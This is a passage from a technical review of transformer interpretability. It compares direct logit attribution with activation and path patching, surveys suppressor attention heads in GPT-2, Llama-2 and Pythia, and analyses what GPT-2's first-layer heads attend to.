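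This is weaker evidence than the GELU-4L experiment. The measure compares a layer's output with the whole stream, so a negative value doesn't identify which component's output is disappearing. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that the streams of neighbouring layers have cosine similarities close to 1, because stream vectors in transformers tend to point in similar directions. A layer that only shortened this shared part of the stream would also get a negative value.

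### Three sources of error

Erasure is one of several ways later components can make a direct score wrong. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, rank heads by how strongly they promote the right answer when a model has to find it in a long text. They multiply a head's output by the answer's unembedding vector, which is DLA without the final normalisation. They list three sources of error, from least to most severe for early heads.

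| Source of error | What happens | Could a learned linear lens correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final normalisation | It rescales contributions by a factor that varies between predictions | Yes |
| Later attention heads | They amplify or cancel the part of the vector that points towards the answer, and can reverse its sign | Yes, in principle |
| Later MLPs | They turn a vector with no direct effect into one that pushes the answer | No |

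The normalisation error inflates scores but roughly preserves the ranking of heads within one prediction. Of the three, only this error disappears in the GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm.

The linear lens in the table is the tuned lens. If $w_y$ is the answer's column in the unembedding, the direct score of a head's output $c$ is $c\,w_y$, and the corrected score is $c\,A_\ell\,w_y$, where $A_\ell$ is the matrix that the lens learned for layer $\ell$. This correction can account for later attention heads because, as long as they attend to the same positions, they multiply whatever $c$ adds to their input by a fixed matrix. That condition is a strong one for a first-layer head, because its output also affects where later heads attend, and that effect passes through softmax, which isn't linear. The lens also works on one position at a time, so it can't follow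 a vector that a later head moves from "France" to "is".

The correction changed little in Gemma-3-27B, the one model where Gema and colleagues describe it in detail. Most high-scoring heads stayed in layers 35 to 60, and the lens added only two candidates from an earlier layer, both in layer 11.

In Gemma-3-12B, the direct score identified several layer-0 heads as important for retrieving the answer. But none of them stood out when Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time and let the later layers respond. They offer two explanations and say they cannot tell which is right. The later layers may cancel or transform what the heads write, so that the direct score measures an effect that never reaches the output. Or the heads may work as part of a group, so that changing one has little effect because others compensate.

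DLA can also miss a head's effect. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines cases where language models write the wrong sign in a mathematical answer. In a Gemma model, some late heads had a DLA score of zero, yet removing them changed the model's preference for the sign it wrote, because they acted only through later MLPs. A first-layer head has many more MLPs after it than a late head does, so a score near zero is very weak evidence that it has no effect.

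### Overshoot and correction in a toy model

Later layers might also oppose a first-layer head because the opposition is part of the calculation. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of vectors that follow the rule

$$a_n = k\,a_{n-1} + d$$

The number $k$ and the vector $d$ differ from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer them from the vectors given so far. It learned to do this with a mean squared error of 0.0001.

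Bhargav and Gu adapted DLA to measure how far each head's output pointed towards the correct next vector. The outputs of the layer-0 heads pointed towards it, the layer-1 heads scored near zero, and the outputs of the layer-2 heads pointed away from it. Bhargav and Gu hypothesize that the layer-0 heads overestimate the next vector and the layer-2 heads correct the overestimate, whereas a literal reading of the scores is that the layer-2 heads make the prediction worse.

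The weights and attention patterns partly support this. All but one of the layer-0 heads attend to the previous vector, and the layer as a whole adds roughly 2.1 to 2.5 times that vector to the current one. The layer-2 heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and write their negatives. In five of the layer-2 heads, Bhargav and Gu replaced the matrices that determine attention with approximations of the identity matrix, which makes a head attend to similar vectors. The error stayed at 0.0001.

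That experiment supports their account of where the layer-2 heads attend, but it doesn't test whether these heads respond to an overshoot in layer 0. Testing that would require removing layer 0's output and checking whether the correction shrinks, as Janiak and colleagues did for erasure. Bhargav and Gu call their account a conjecture, and their model processes numbers, not text. If language models do something similar, a first-layer head might lower a provisional estimate for "Paris" too far, and later layers would routinely raise it again. A negative DLA score would then reflect an intermediate step of the calculation.

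### Activation patching

To find out whether a head's effect survives the later layers, one has to change the head's output and let those layers respond. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is":

1. Run the model on the Italy prompt and save the head's output at every position.
2. Run the model on the France prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved vectors.
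3. Let every component after the head recompute its output.
4. Compare the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" with its value in an ordinary run on the France prompt.

If the logit difference falls, the head's usual output was necessary for the full preference for "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call this test noising. Denoising instead puts the head's output from the France prompt into a run on the Italy prompt, to test whether that output is sufficient to bring "Paris" back.

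The two directions can give different results. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, restoring the first-layer head alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because the neuron in the next layer also needs "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone does, because its saved value comes from a run in which the head had already contributed to it. A patch in a later layer therefore includes the effects of everything before it.

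Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. If a suppressor writes the same vector on both, zero ablation can reveal its effect but patching cannot.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's total effect. Path patching measures how much of the effect travels along a chosen route. Wang and colleagues introduced a procedure for a sender head and one or more receivers, such as later heads:

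1. Run the model on the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on an alternative prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced. Hold all other heads at their original values, but let MLPs and LayerNorms recompute. Save what the receiver would compute from this altered input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's activation with the saved one, and measure the change in logit difference.

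The receiver can also be the final stream, in which case Wang and colleagues call the result the sender's direct effect on the logits. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect differently, holding the MLPs fixed too. Wang and colleagues' version recomputes the MLPs, so for a first-layer head in GPT-2 Medium it includes any influence through all 24 of them, and the two quantities could be very different.

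Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two components, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. If we treat each appearance as a separate copy, we can change the input along one path without changing it along the others.

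A numerical example shows how erasure looks under different methods. Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = -\max(0, z-1)$. For $x = 1$, the component $f_0$ adds 2 to the stream, which makes it 3, and $f_1$ then subtracts 2. The table gives the output when $x$ changes from 1 to 0 on some of the paths.

| Paths on which the input changes | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $f_0$ straight to the output | −1 |
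| $f_0$ to $f_1$ to the output | 3 |
| Both of these | 1 |

DLA attributes +2 to $f_0$, which is correct for the direct path. Activation patching of $f_0$ changes both paths at once, so it shows no net effect. Path patching measures the direct effect (+2) and the indirect effect (−2) separately, so it can distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that reads the signal and cancels it.

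Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer language model without MLPs. Two heads in its last layer were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The hypothesis that the content these heads copy depends only on the raw embedding of the copied token explained 64.1% of their effect, on a scale where 100% means the same loss as the full model on every token and 0% means no better than if the induction heads were irrelevant. Including the routes from that token through the eight first-layer heads at the same position raised the figure to 86.2%. The induction heads thus relied on what first-layer heads had written, and a direct score for those first-layer heads would omit this contribution.

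The hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note. A high score is informative only if the hypothesis excludes paths that the effect could have taken.

### Why every early effect crosses every middle layer

Some routes exclude nothing. Let $X^m$ be the residual stream after layer $m$, with one vector for each position in the text. In the equations that Ferrando and colleagues give for a transformer layer, the only input is the stream from the layer before. Each layer is therefore a fixed function $F_m$ of the previous stream, and the logits $z$ are a fixed function $U$ of the last one. For GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers,

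$$X^m = F_m(X^{m-1}), \qquad z = U(X^{23})$$

Substituting one layer into the next, from any middle layer $m$ onwards, gives

$$z = U\big(F_{23}(\cdots F_{m+1}(X^m)\cdots)\big)$$

Nothing from before layer $m$ appears in this expression except through $X^m$.

Suppose that altering or removing a first-layer head changes the stream after layer $m$ from $X^m$ to $\tilde X^m$. Restoring $X^m$ at every position returns the logits exactly to their original values, because the expression has the same input as before. Inserting $\tilde X^m$ into an otherwise ordinary run reproduces the head's entire effect. The complete stream after layer 10, 11 or 12 therefore carries 100% of the effect of every first-layer component. This follows from the architecture alone, so it holds for every prompt and even for a model with random weights.

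The direct effect also crosses the middle layers, because the head's unchanged vector is part of $X^m$. An effect that passes through the stream at layer 11 may therefore be direct or indirect.

Patching the stream at a single position can show whether the effect is still at "France" or has already moved to "is". Patching a single head in layer 11 can show whether that head passes the effect on. The architecture doesn't guarantee that it does, because the effect can also bypass the head through the stream.

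A route can also be a single direction within the stream. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, and $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the original and altered stream vectors at one position, the patched vector is

$$x' = x - (x\cdot u)\,u + (\tilde x\cdot u)\,u$$

This replaces only the part of $x$ along $u$. However, anyone who chooses $u$ after seeing the result can make it parallel to $\tilde x - x$. Then $x'$ equals $\tilde x$, and the patch transfers the whole change at that position. A direction is therefore informative only if it comes from one set of prompts and also works on others.

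*Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* gives a figure of about 67% for a route from layer 0 to layer 11, and the meaning of that figure thus depends on how narrow the route is. Readers also need the total effect to interpret such a percentage. In the example with $f_0$ and $f_1$, the routes contribute +2 and −2, so the total is zero and neither route has a meaningful percentage. If the erasure were slightly incomplete and the routes contributed +2 and −1.5, the direct route would account for 400% of the total.

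## Which heads are known suppressors, and where do they sit?

The two suppressor heads with the strongest evidence are L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small. They are in the last two of the model's 12 layers, so findings about them can't show that a first-layer head suppresses anything. But the work on them does show how much evidence it takes to establish what a suppressor does.

### Negative heads in GPT-2 small

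Wang and colleagues found both heads in the task about Mary, John and the drink. They used path patching to measure how each head's output at the last word affects the logits, replacing that output with the one from a sentence of the same form about three unrelated people. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", while replacing L10H7 or L11H10 sharply raised it.

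The first three are "name movers", which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The other two, the "negative name movers", also attend to names but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues checked this by passing the residual stream at a name's position, taken after the first MLP, through each head's OV circuit and converting the output to token scores. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples. With the sign of the OV circuit reversed, it was in the top five 98% of the time for the negative name movers, compared with 12% for an average head.

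Wang and colleagues speculate that training produces heads that work against the right answer because they help the model "hedge". A language model's training loss on each token is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model is right, raising its confidence from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.1 nats. If it is wrong, and the true token's probability falls from 10% to 1%, the loss rises by 2.3 nats. A head that tempers confident predictions could therefore reduce the average loss even if those predictions are usually right.

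The same circuit contains a more indirect kind of suppression. Four "S-inhibition" heads attend to the second "John" and write a vector that shifts the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads thus keep the score of "John" down without writing directly against it. They rely on earlier heads that detect the repeated name, so an early head could take part in suppression this way.

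### Copy suppression in L10H7

Names turned out to be a special case. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that L10H7 has one main role across all the text that GPT-2 small was trained on, which is to lower the score of a token that the model is about to repeat. They describe three steps, using the unfinished sentence "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict "love", a token that is already in the text.
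2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" because the stream now predicts that token.
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

They first looked for this pattern in ordinary web text, sampling from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. All three steps were visible in 80% of the sample: a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before L10H7, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

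For a more general test, McDougall and colleagues computed L10H7's token-by-token matrix from effective embeddings. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to it. Ten tokens are 0.02% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so chance can't explain this figure. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

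Step 2 needed separate evidence, because a head that lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to is a copy suppressor only if it attends to the token the model is predicting. McDougall and colleagues used one token's unembedding vector as the head's query input, to imitate a residual stream that predicts that token. They used the effective embedding of every token as the key inputs. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the matching token got the highest attention score.

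GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so L10H7 might attend to any token that resembles the current one. McDougall and colleagues tested this using effective embeddings on both sides. The match became much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to a prediction and not just to similarity. They acknowledge that this idealised input doesn't fully reproduce how the head attends in practice.

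### How much of the head this explains

A head can do what a theory predicts and also do many other things. To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression accounts for, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token it came from. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

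$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical. For example, if removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 nats on average and replacing it with the stripped-down head changed them by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most.

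Restricting only what the head writes left 81.1% of the effect, while restricting only where it reads left 95.2%. So L10H7 does something besides making the token it attends to less likely, but it rarely does anything important when it attends to tokens that the model isn't predicting.

All these percentages are for the head's direct effect on the logits. McDougall and colleagues could focus on the direct effect because they had ablated the direct and indirect routes separately and found that most of L10H7's effect on the loss was direct. A first-layer head would need the same check. McDougall and colleagues also leave open exactly when L10H7 suppresses a token and how strongly, so the theory describes the head's role better than it predicts its output on a given sentence.

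### When the copied prediction disappears

L10H7 responds to a prediction, so removing the components that make that prediction changes its output. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers in the indirect-object task, the negative heads had less of a prediction to suppress. They therefore suppressed "Mary" less, which made up for part of the damage. This is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one.

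If head $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference before the removal and $y_c$ after it, its share of the self-repair is $(y_c - x_c)/\sum_i (y_i - x_i)$, where the sum covers all later heads. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which instead attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit when the name movers are removed.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. L11H10 suppresses a token less when L10H7 has already suppressed it, and more when L10H7 is removed. Measuring a head's effect by removing it can therefore understate how much it normally suppresses.

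L10H7 also comes close to the preprint's idea of a head that favours hedging. Subtracting its output from the final stream lowers the entropy of the predictions, whereas subtracting the output of most other heads raises it. Removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues say that training may have produced the head because it improves calibration, or that better calibration may be a by-product of suppressing naive copying.

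Another theory is that these heads correct for shared embedding and unembedding vectors, which make every token predict itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues still found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, where the two sets of vectors are separate.

McDougall and colleagues also ran the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, the model in the preprint. The two heads that stood out were among the three with the most negative direct scores on the indirect-object task. GPT-2 Medium therefore seems to have copy suppressors too, but the researchers did not work out how these heads function in as much detail as they did for L10H7.

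### Forbidden words in Llama-2

GPT-2 small suppresses repeated tokens without being told to. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied suppression on request. They told Llama-2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word but never to use a particular word, and then asked for a fact. If the question is which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, forbidding "California" conflicts with answering truthfully, but forbidding "Florida" does not. Among facts that the model knew and that the instruction strongly affected, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

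The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of 32 heads. Its final stream at the last position is a sum of 1,057 vectors, of which 1,024 come from attention heads, 32 from MLPs and one from the embedding. Tony Wang and colleagues ran the model with the harmless instruction and replaced one vector at a time with its value from the conflicting run, keeping the others fixed, and measured the change in the log-odds of the right answer. They then ranked the components by this change and replaced them cumulatively, starting with the strongest suppressor.

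Replacing the top 35 components, 28 attention heads and seven MLPs, suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. The number hardly changed with scale, at 36 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 for the 70-billion-parameter model. So few strong suppressors can match the net effect of the whole set because some of the other components make the forbidden answer more likely.

The ten most important heads put an average of 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. They also tended to lower the logit of whatever token they attended to. Tony Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing a head's effect on the token it attends to with its effect on other tokens; the top ten averaged −1.22, and the other heads averaged 0.12.

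The heads behind these averages differ widely. L18H9, the strongest suppressor, gave 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, while L31H27, which ranked twelfth, gave it only 0.04%. L19H13 attended more to the forbidden word than L31H27 and had a more suppressive OV circuit, yet it was not among the 35. Attention to a word and a negative entry in the OV matrix are therefore not enough to identify a suppressor, even in a late layer.

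Tony Wang and colleagues couldn't fully work out why any one of these heads attends where it does. They did find that L18H9 attends to the forbidden word at full strength only after earlier layers have added information to the residual stream at both that word and the last position. Early components therefore influence whether this suppressor operates, but the ranking leaves out this influence because it is based only on direct effects.

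An adversarial prompt showed that the mechanism is crude. L27H29 tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the 7-billion-parameter model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When Tony Wang and colleagues changed the description of the model from "an obedient assistant" to "an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, and the wrong answer "San Francisco" became the most likely.

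Tony Wang and colleagues reversed much of this by restoring components from the run without the added words. Restoring the top suppressor head brought "California" back to 37.3%, restoring the top three heads brought it to 59.9%, and also restoring the top four MLPs brought it to 94.3%. This is good causal evidence that the suppressors were responsible, and it shows that they can suppress a correct answer that nobody has forbidden. The same trick worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but they found no version that worked on the largest model, whose heads they had not analysed in the same detail.

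### Do late heads favour facts over copied falsehoods?

In *Forbidden Facts*, suppressors stop the model from giving a true answer. Suppression can also help a model answer truthfully when the text contains a falsehood. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". It ranked the copied falsehood above the true answer in 96% of cases.

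L10H7 and L11H10 again stood out, accounting for 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions that heads made to the falsehood's lead over the fact. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit more than any other head did. This helped "Apple" relative to "Google", but the heads did not raise "Apple" itself; its logit from them was below the average for their layers.

Interventions supported this account. Removing the two heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention from the last position to "Google" by five raised the share to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

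Three reproductions appeared in 2025. Maria Heuss is an author of all three, according to ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, so they aren't fully independent of each other. All three confirm that a few heads in GPT-2 small strongly influence this competition, but their accounts of what those heads do differ from that of Ortu and colleagues, and partly from each other.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods by replacing the false statement in the prompt with a true one. The prompt stated that Apple developed the iPhone, then asked for the same sentence again. Boosting the heads still reduced accuracy, which should not have happened if they suppressed only falsehoods. GPT-2 small's share of correct answers fell below 90% when the heads' attention was multiplied by five, and below 70% when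 it was multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also".

In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer was already part of the subject's name. With attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the right answer for 71% of those prompts but for only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the fact nor the falsehood. Much of the apparent gain in factual recall thus came from prompts where the model could copy the right answer from the subject's name once the heads had suppressed the copied falsehood.

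Another weakness of the original prompts is that many use facts the model doesn't complete correctly even without the redefinition, which Ortu and colleagues intended to exclude. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B's for 9,137. After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues still reproduced the main results about attention heads in both models.

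The results generalised less well to other models and prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues found far less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, where one head strongly promoted the falsehood but support for the fact was spread over several heads. They also report that boosting the GPT-2 heads did not work for subjects that are rare in the original data. Campregher and colleagues found that a head's contribution depends on the kind of answer. L24H5 of Pythia-6.9B favoured the falsehood when the answer was a location and the fact when it was a language, so its average contribution over all prompts was close to zero.

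Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, instead interpret the GPT-2 heads as "copy regulators" that reduce copying of falsehoods and increase copying of facts. This is hard to reconcile with the test by Campregher and colleagues, in which boosting the heads reduced correct copying after the falsehood was replaced with the truth.

Some of the disagreement may come from prompts where the subject's name contains the answer. Boosting attention to the false token lowers only that token's score, so a true token elsewhere in the prompt can score higher even if the heads don't treat true and false tokens differently.

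Ortu and colleagues' claim that two late heads strongly affect whether GPT-2 small repeats a falsehood still holds. When Campregher and colleagues modified random heads in the same layers by factors of up to ten, the model mostly kept repeating the falsehood, so the effect is specific to the two heads. General copy suppression fits the results better than factual recall, which the evidence does not support as a description of these heads. It also agrees with the weights of L10H7, which lower the logit of nearly every token the head attends to.

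Campregher and colleagues demonstrated the harm to true copies by making the heads five or ten times as strong as usual. At normal strength the harm may be small, since a model that has just read the answer usually favours it by a large margin.

### Earlier answers in a list

A model should sometimes suppress a true answer. For example, when listing three cities in China, it should not repeat "Beijing" after writing it once. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied such lists in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using cities of a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor. They included only cases where all three answers were correct.

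Yan and Jia found that the MLPs in the middle and later layers raise the logits of all three answers at every step, even those the model has already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits again. To show this, Yan and Jia added up what all the heads in a layer wrote as a result of attending to an earlier answer, and multiplied the sum by the unembedding.

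The later MLPs then strengthen the suppression. When Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to an earlier answer, the MLPs suppressed that answer less. They also gave less support to the remaining answers, so attending to "Beijing" helps the model both avoid repeating it and recall "Shanghai". Intervening on this attention therefore has two effects, which can't be separated by measuring a single change in the final prediction.

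Yan and Jia classified every head by whether its output raised or lowered the subject and the answers unusually strongly. Heads that often raised them also tended to lower them often, so a head's average score could hide both roles. Yan and Jia did not identify specialised suppressor heads like L10H7, and they used only one prompt wording per model and dataset.

### Where these heads sit

The table gives each head's depth on a scale where 0% is the first layer and 100% the last.

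| Model | Head | Depth | What it suppresses | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L10H7 | 91% | A predicted token that is already in the text | Weights, ordinary text, separate ablation of direct and indirect routes |
| GPT-2 small | L11H10 | 100% | Names and copied falsehoods | Weights, path patching, boosted attention |
| Llama-2 7B chat | L18H9 | 58% | The forbidden word | Weights, attention, patching of direct effects |
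| Llama-2 7B chat | L27H29 | 87% | The forbidden word, and sometimes "California" | Attention, adversarial prompt |
| Llama-2 7B chat | L31H27 | 100% | The forbidden word | Patching of direct effects |
| Pythia-6.9B | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | 55–68% | Copied tokens, true or false | Direct scores, boosted attention |
| Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B | No single head | About 90% and above | Earlier answers in a list | Direct scores of attention to those answers |

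None of these heads is in the first layer, and the earliest is just past the middle of its model. In GPT-2 Medium, the same relative depth would be around layer 12 or 13.

Early heads are absent partly because of how people searched. Most of these studies ranked heads by their direct effect on the logits, which favours late heads. Ortu and colleagues found almost no contribution from layers 0 to 4 of GPT-2 small, but they used direct scores, which they warn can fail in early layers. The path patching by Wang and colleagues is better evidence because it let the MLPs' outputs change in response. It could have detected a first-layer head that suppressed "Mary" through MLPs at the last position, but no such head had a large effect. It would still have missed a head that worked through later heads, or one that wrote the same vector whatever the names were.

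A first-layer head also can't work the same way as L10H7, because L10H7 acts on a prediction that earlier components have written into the residual stream, and a first-layer head reads only the token and position vectors. In a model with shared embedding and unembedding vectors, a token's vector already favours repeating that token. A first-layer head could counteract that, but after "The capital of France is" it would lower the logit for "is", not "Paris".

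A more important difference is that all the suppressed tokens in the table are already in the prompt, usually at a position the head attends to. "Paris" does not appear in "The capital of France is", so a first-layer head would have to suppress it while attending to "France" or another word, or act through later components, as the S-inhibition heads do.

To match the evidence for L10H7, a study of such a head would have to identify which words trigger the suppression, show the pattern in both the weights and ordinary text, and measure the direct and indirect effects separately. It would also have to remove all the head's other functions and show that most of its effect remains.

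## What do first-layer heads normally do?

A first-layer head reads only token and position vectors. In "The capital of France is", the vector it reads at "France" is the same as in any other text with "France" in fourth place. That vector can't reflect the word "capital", because no earlier layer has moved information between positions.

A first-layer head's output is a weighted average of vectors $u_i$, where $u_i$ is what the OV circuit produces from the token at position $i$. Each $u_i$ depends only on that token and its position, and each attention score depends only on that token, the current token and their positions.

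When the head runs at "is", the components that recall "Paris" have not run yet, so there is no recalled fact for it to suppress. It can use at most an association already present in the embeddings. Training may well place "France" and "Paris" close together, but that closeness doesn't depend on the question in the prompt.

An average of single-token vectors also can't respond to a combination of words, so a first-layer head can't suppress "Paris" only when "capital" and "France" are both present. "Capital" might suppress city names in general and "France" might suppress French words, and the two effects would add up on "Paris". But each word would still have its effect without the other, although the strength would differ because the words compete for attention. Detecting the combination requires a component that responds nonlinearly to the sum, such as a neuron in MLP0.

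### What suppressing a fact could mean here

Within these limits, a first-layer head could still lower the logit of a right answer in several ways.

A first-layer head could apply the same push in every text. Suppose the vectors $u_i$ for all tokens share a component that points away from capitalised names. Attention weights sum to one, so the head always writes this component at full strength. Removing the head would raise the logit of "Paris" after both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". It would also raise the logit difference between "Paris" and "the", but might hardly change the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon".

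The push could also depend on a word in the prompt. If the head attends to "France" and its OV circuit turns "France" into a vector that pushes against "Paris", the head suppresses "Paris" here but not in a prompt about Egypt. It would also suppress "Paris" after "My friend from France lives in", where "Paris" is only a guess.

Finally, the head could suppress "Paris" indirectly, for example by weakening a signal that later layers use to recognise a question about capitals.

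All three would count as suppression in an experiment that removes the head and measures the logit of the right answer. None of them requires the head to distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Separating position from content

The first layer of GPT-2 small is simple enough to analyse largely from its weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separates how much a head attends to a position from how much it attends to a particular token. An attention score is roughly a position part plus a content part. Softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product, so the weight that position $n$ gives to position $i$ is

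$$A_i \approx \frac{k_i\,c(t_i)}{\sum_{j\le n} k_j\,c(t_j)}$$

The positional kernel $k_i$ is the attention that position $i$ would get if every token in the text were identical. The factor $c(t)$ raises or lowers this for token $t$. If "France" and "of" are at two positions with equal kernel weights, and $c$ is 3 for "France" and 1 for "of", they get 75% and 25% of the attention.

LayerNorm prevents the separation from being exact, because it divides the sum of the token and position vectors by a number that depends on both. Gibson replaces this divisor with two approximations. The content part uses the current token's position vector instead of the earlier token's. This changes little, because the lengths of position vectors vary slowly along the text. The position part uses one typical length for all token vectors. On 100 random web texts, the approximate attention pattern typically put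 only about 5% of the attention in different places than the true pattern did.

The kernels have three shapes. Some heads concentrate on nearby positions, some spread their attention broadly with a slow decay, and some attend almost equally to the whole text. Together with the tokens that each head favours, this suggests a rough grouping of the layer's 12 heads:

| Heads in GPT-2 small | Where they attend | Apparent role |
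|---|---|---|
| L0H3, L0H4, L0H7 | Mainly the last five tokens | Joining word pieces and familiar phrases |
| L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9, L0H10 | Broadly, decaying over about 50 tokens | Averaging the surrounding text |
| L0H1, L0H5 | Other copies of the current token | Detecting repetition |
| L0H11 | Much like the averaging heads | Unclear |

The groups overlap. L0H10 also favours copies of the current token, but spreads its attention fairly evenly when there are none. Of the two duplicate-token heads, L0H1 finds only nearby copies, while L0H5 finds them almost equally well at any distance.

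### Joining word pieces

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) independently analysed the same layer in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. They split each attention score into six terms. One term compares the current token with an earlier one, regardless of their positions. In L0H1 this term is highest when the two tokens are identical, which agrees with the table.

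L0H7 instead favours tokens that form a word or name with the current one. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". When the current token is "iens", L0H7 gives the highest two of its 50,257 scores to "sap" and "Al" (as in "Aliens"). When it is "Jackson", the highest scores go to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

For each of the 12 heads, Kamoda and colleagues tested how well this term identifies the tokens that most often come just before the current one in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, L0H7 scored highest, at 0.88. The duplicate-token heads scored only 0.40 (L0H1) and 0.29 (L0H5), as expected. But L0H11 (0.81), L0H6 (0.79) and L0H0 (0.73) scored higher than L0H4 (0.69) and L0H3 (0.63), which the table lists as joining heads.

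The difference may arise because this test ignores distance. A head that attends broadly can favour likely neighbours of the current token without picking out the one actually next to it. Still, the scores suggest that the division between joining and averaging is less sharp than the table implies.

Another of the six terms depends only on the attended token, and in several heads it is larger for rare tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in L0H7 and −0.31 in L0H1. In "The capital of France is", this term alone would tend to make these heads attend more to "France" than to "of". Strong attention to the subject of a factual question is therefore weak evidence that a first-layer head has anything to do with facts.

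### Averaging about 50 tokens

The six averaging heads are easier to describe together, because the denominator of the attention formula is nearly constant for them. That denominator is itself an average of the content factors $c(t_j)$, weighted by the kernel. If one treats the tokens as independent draws from a fixed distribution, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j k_j\,c(t_j)\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(c)\sum_j k_j^2$$

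For a kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens, the last sum is $1/m$, so the denominator's standard deviation is 14% of a single content factor's with 50 tokens and 45% with 5. Real words aren't independent, but Gibson found that the six heads' denominators still cluster around typical values in ordinary web text. The denominators of L0H0, L0H6 and L0H8 vary most because they are sensitive to how many common function words, such as "the" and "of", the text contains. Code has an unusual share of these words and gives outlying values for L0H6 and L0H8.

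If the denominator is a constant $D_h$ for each head $h$, and the six heads share one kernel, their combined output is

$$\sum_h h_n \approx \sum_{i\le n} k_i\,g(t_i), \qquad g(t) = \sum_h \frac{c_h(t)\,u_h(t)}{D_h}$$

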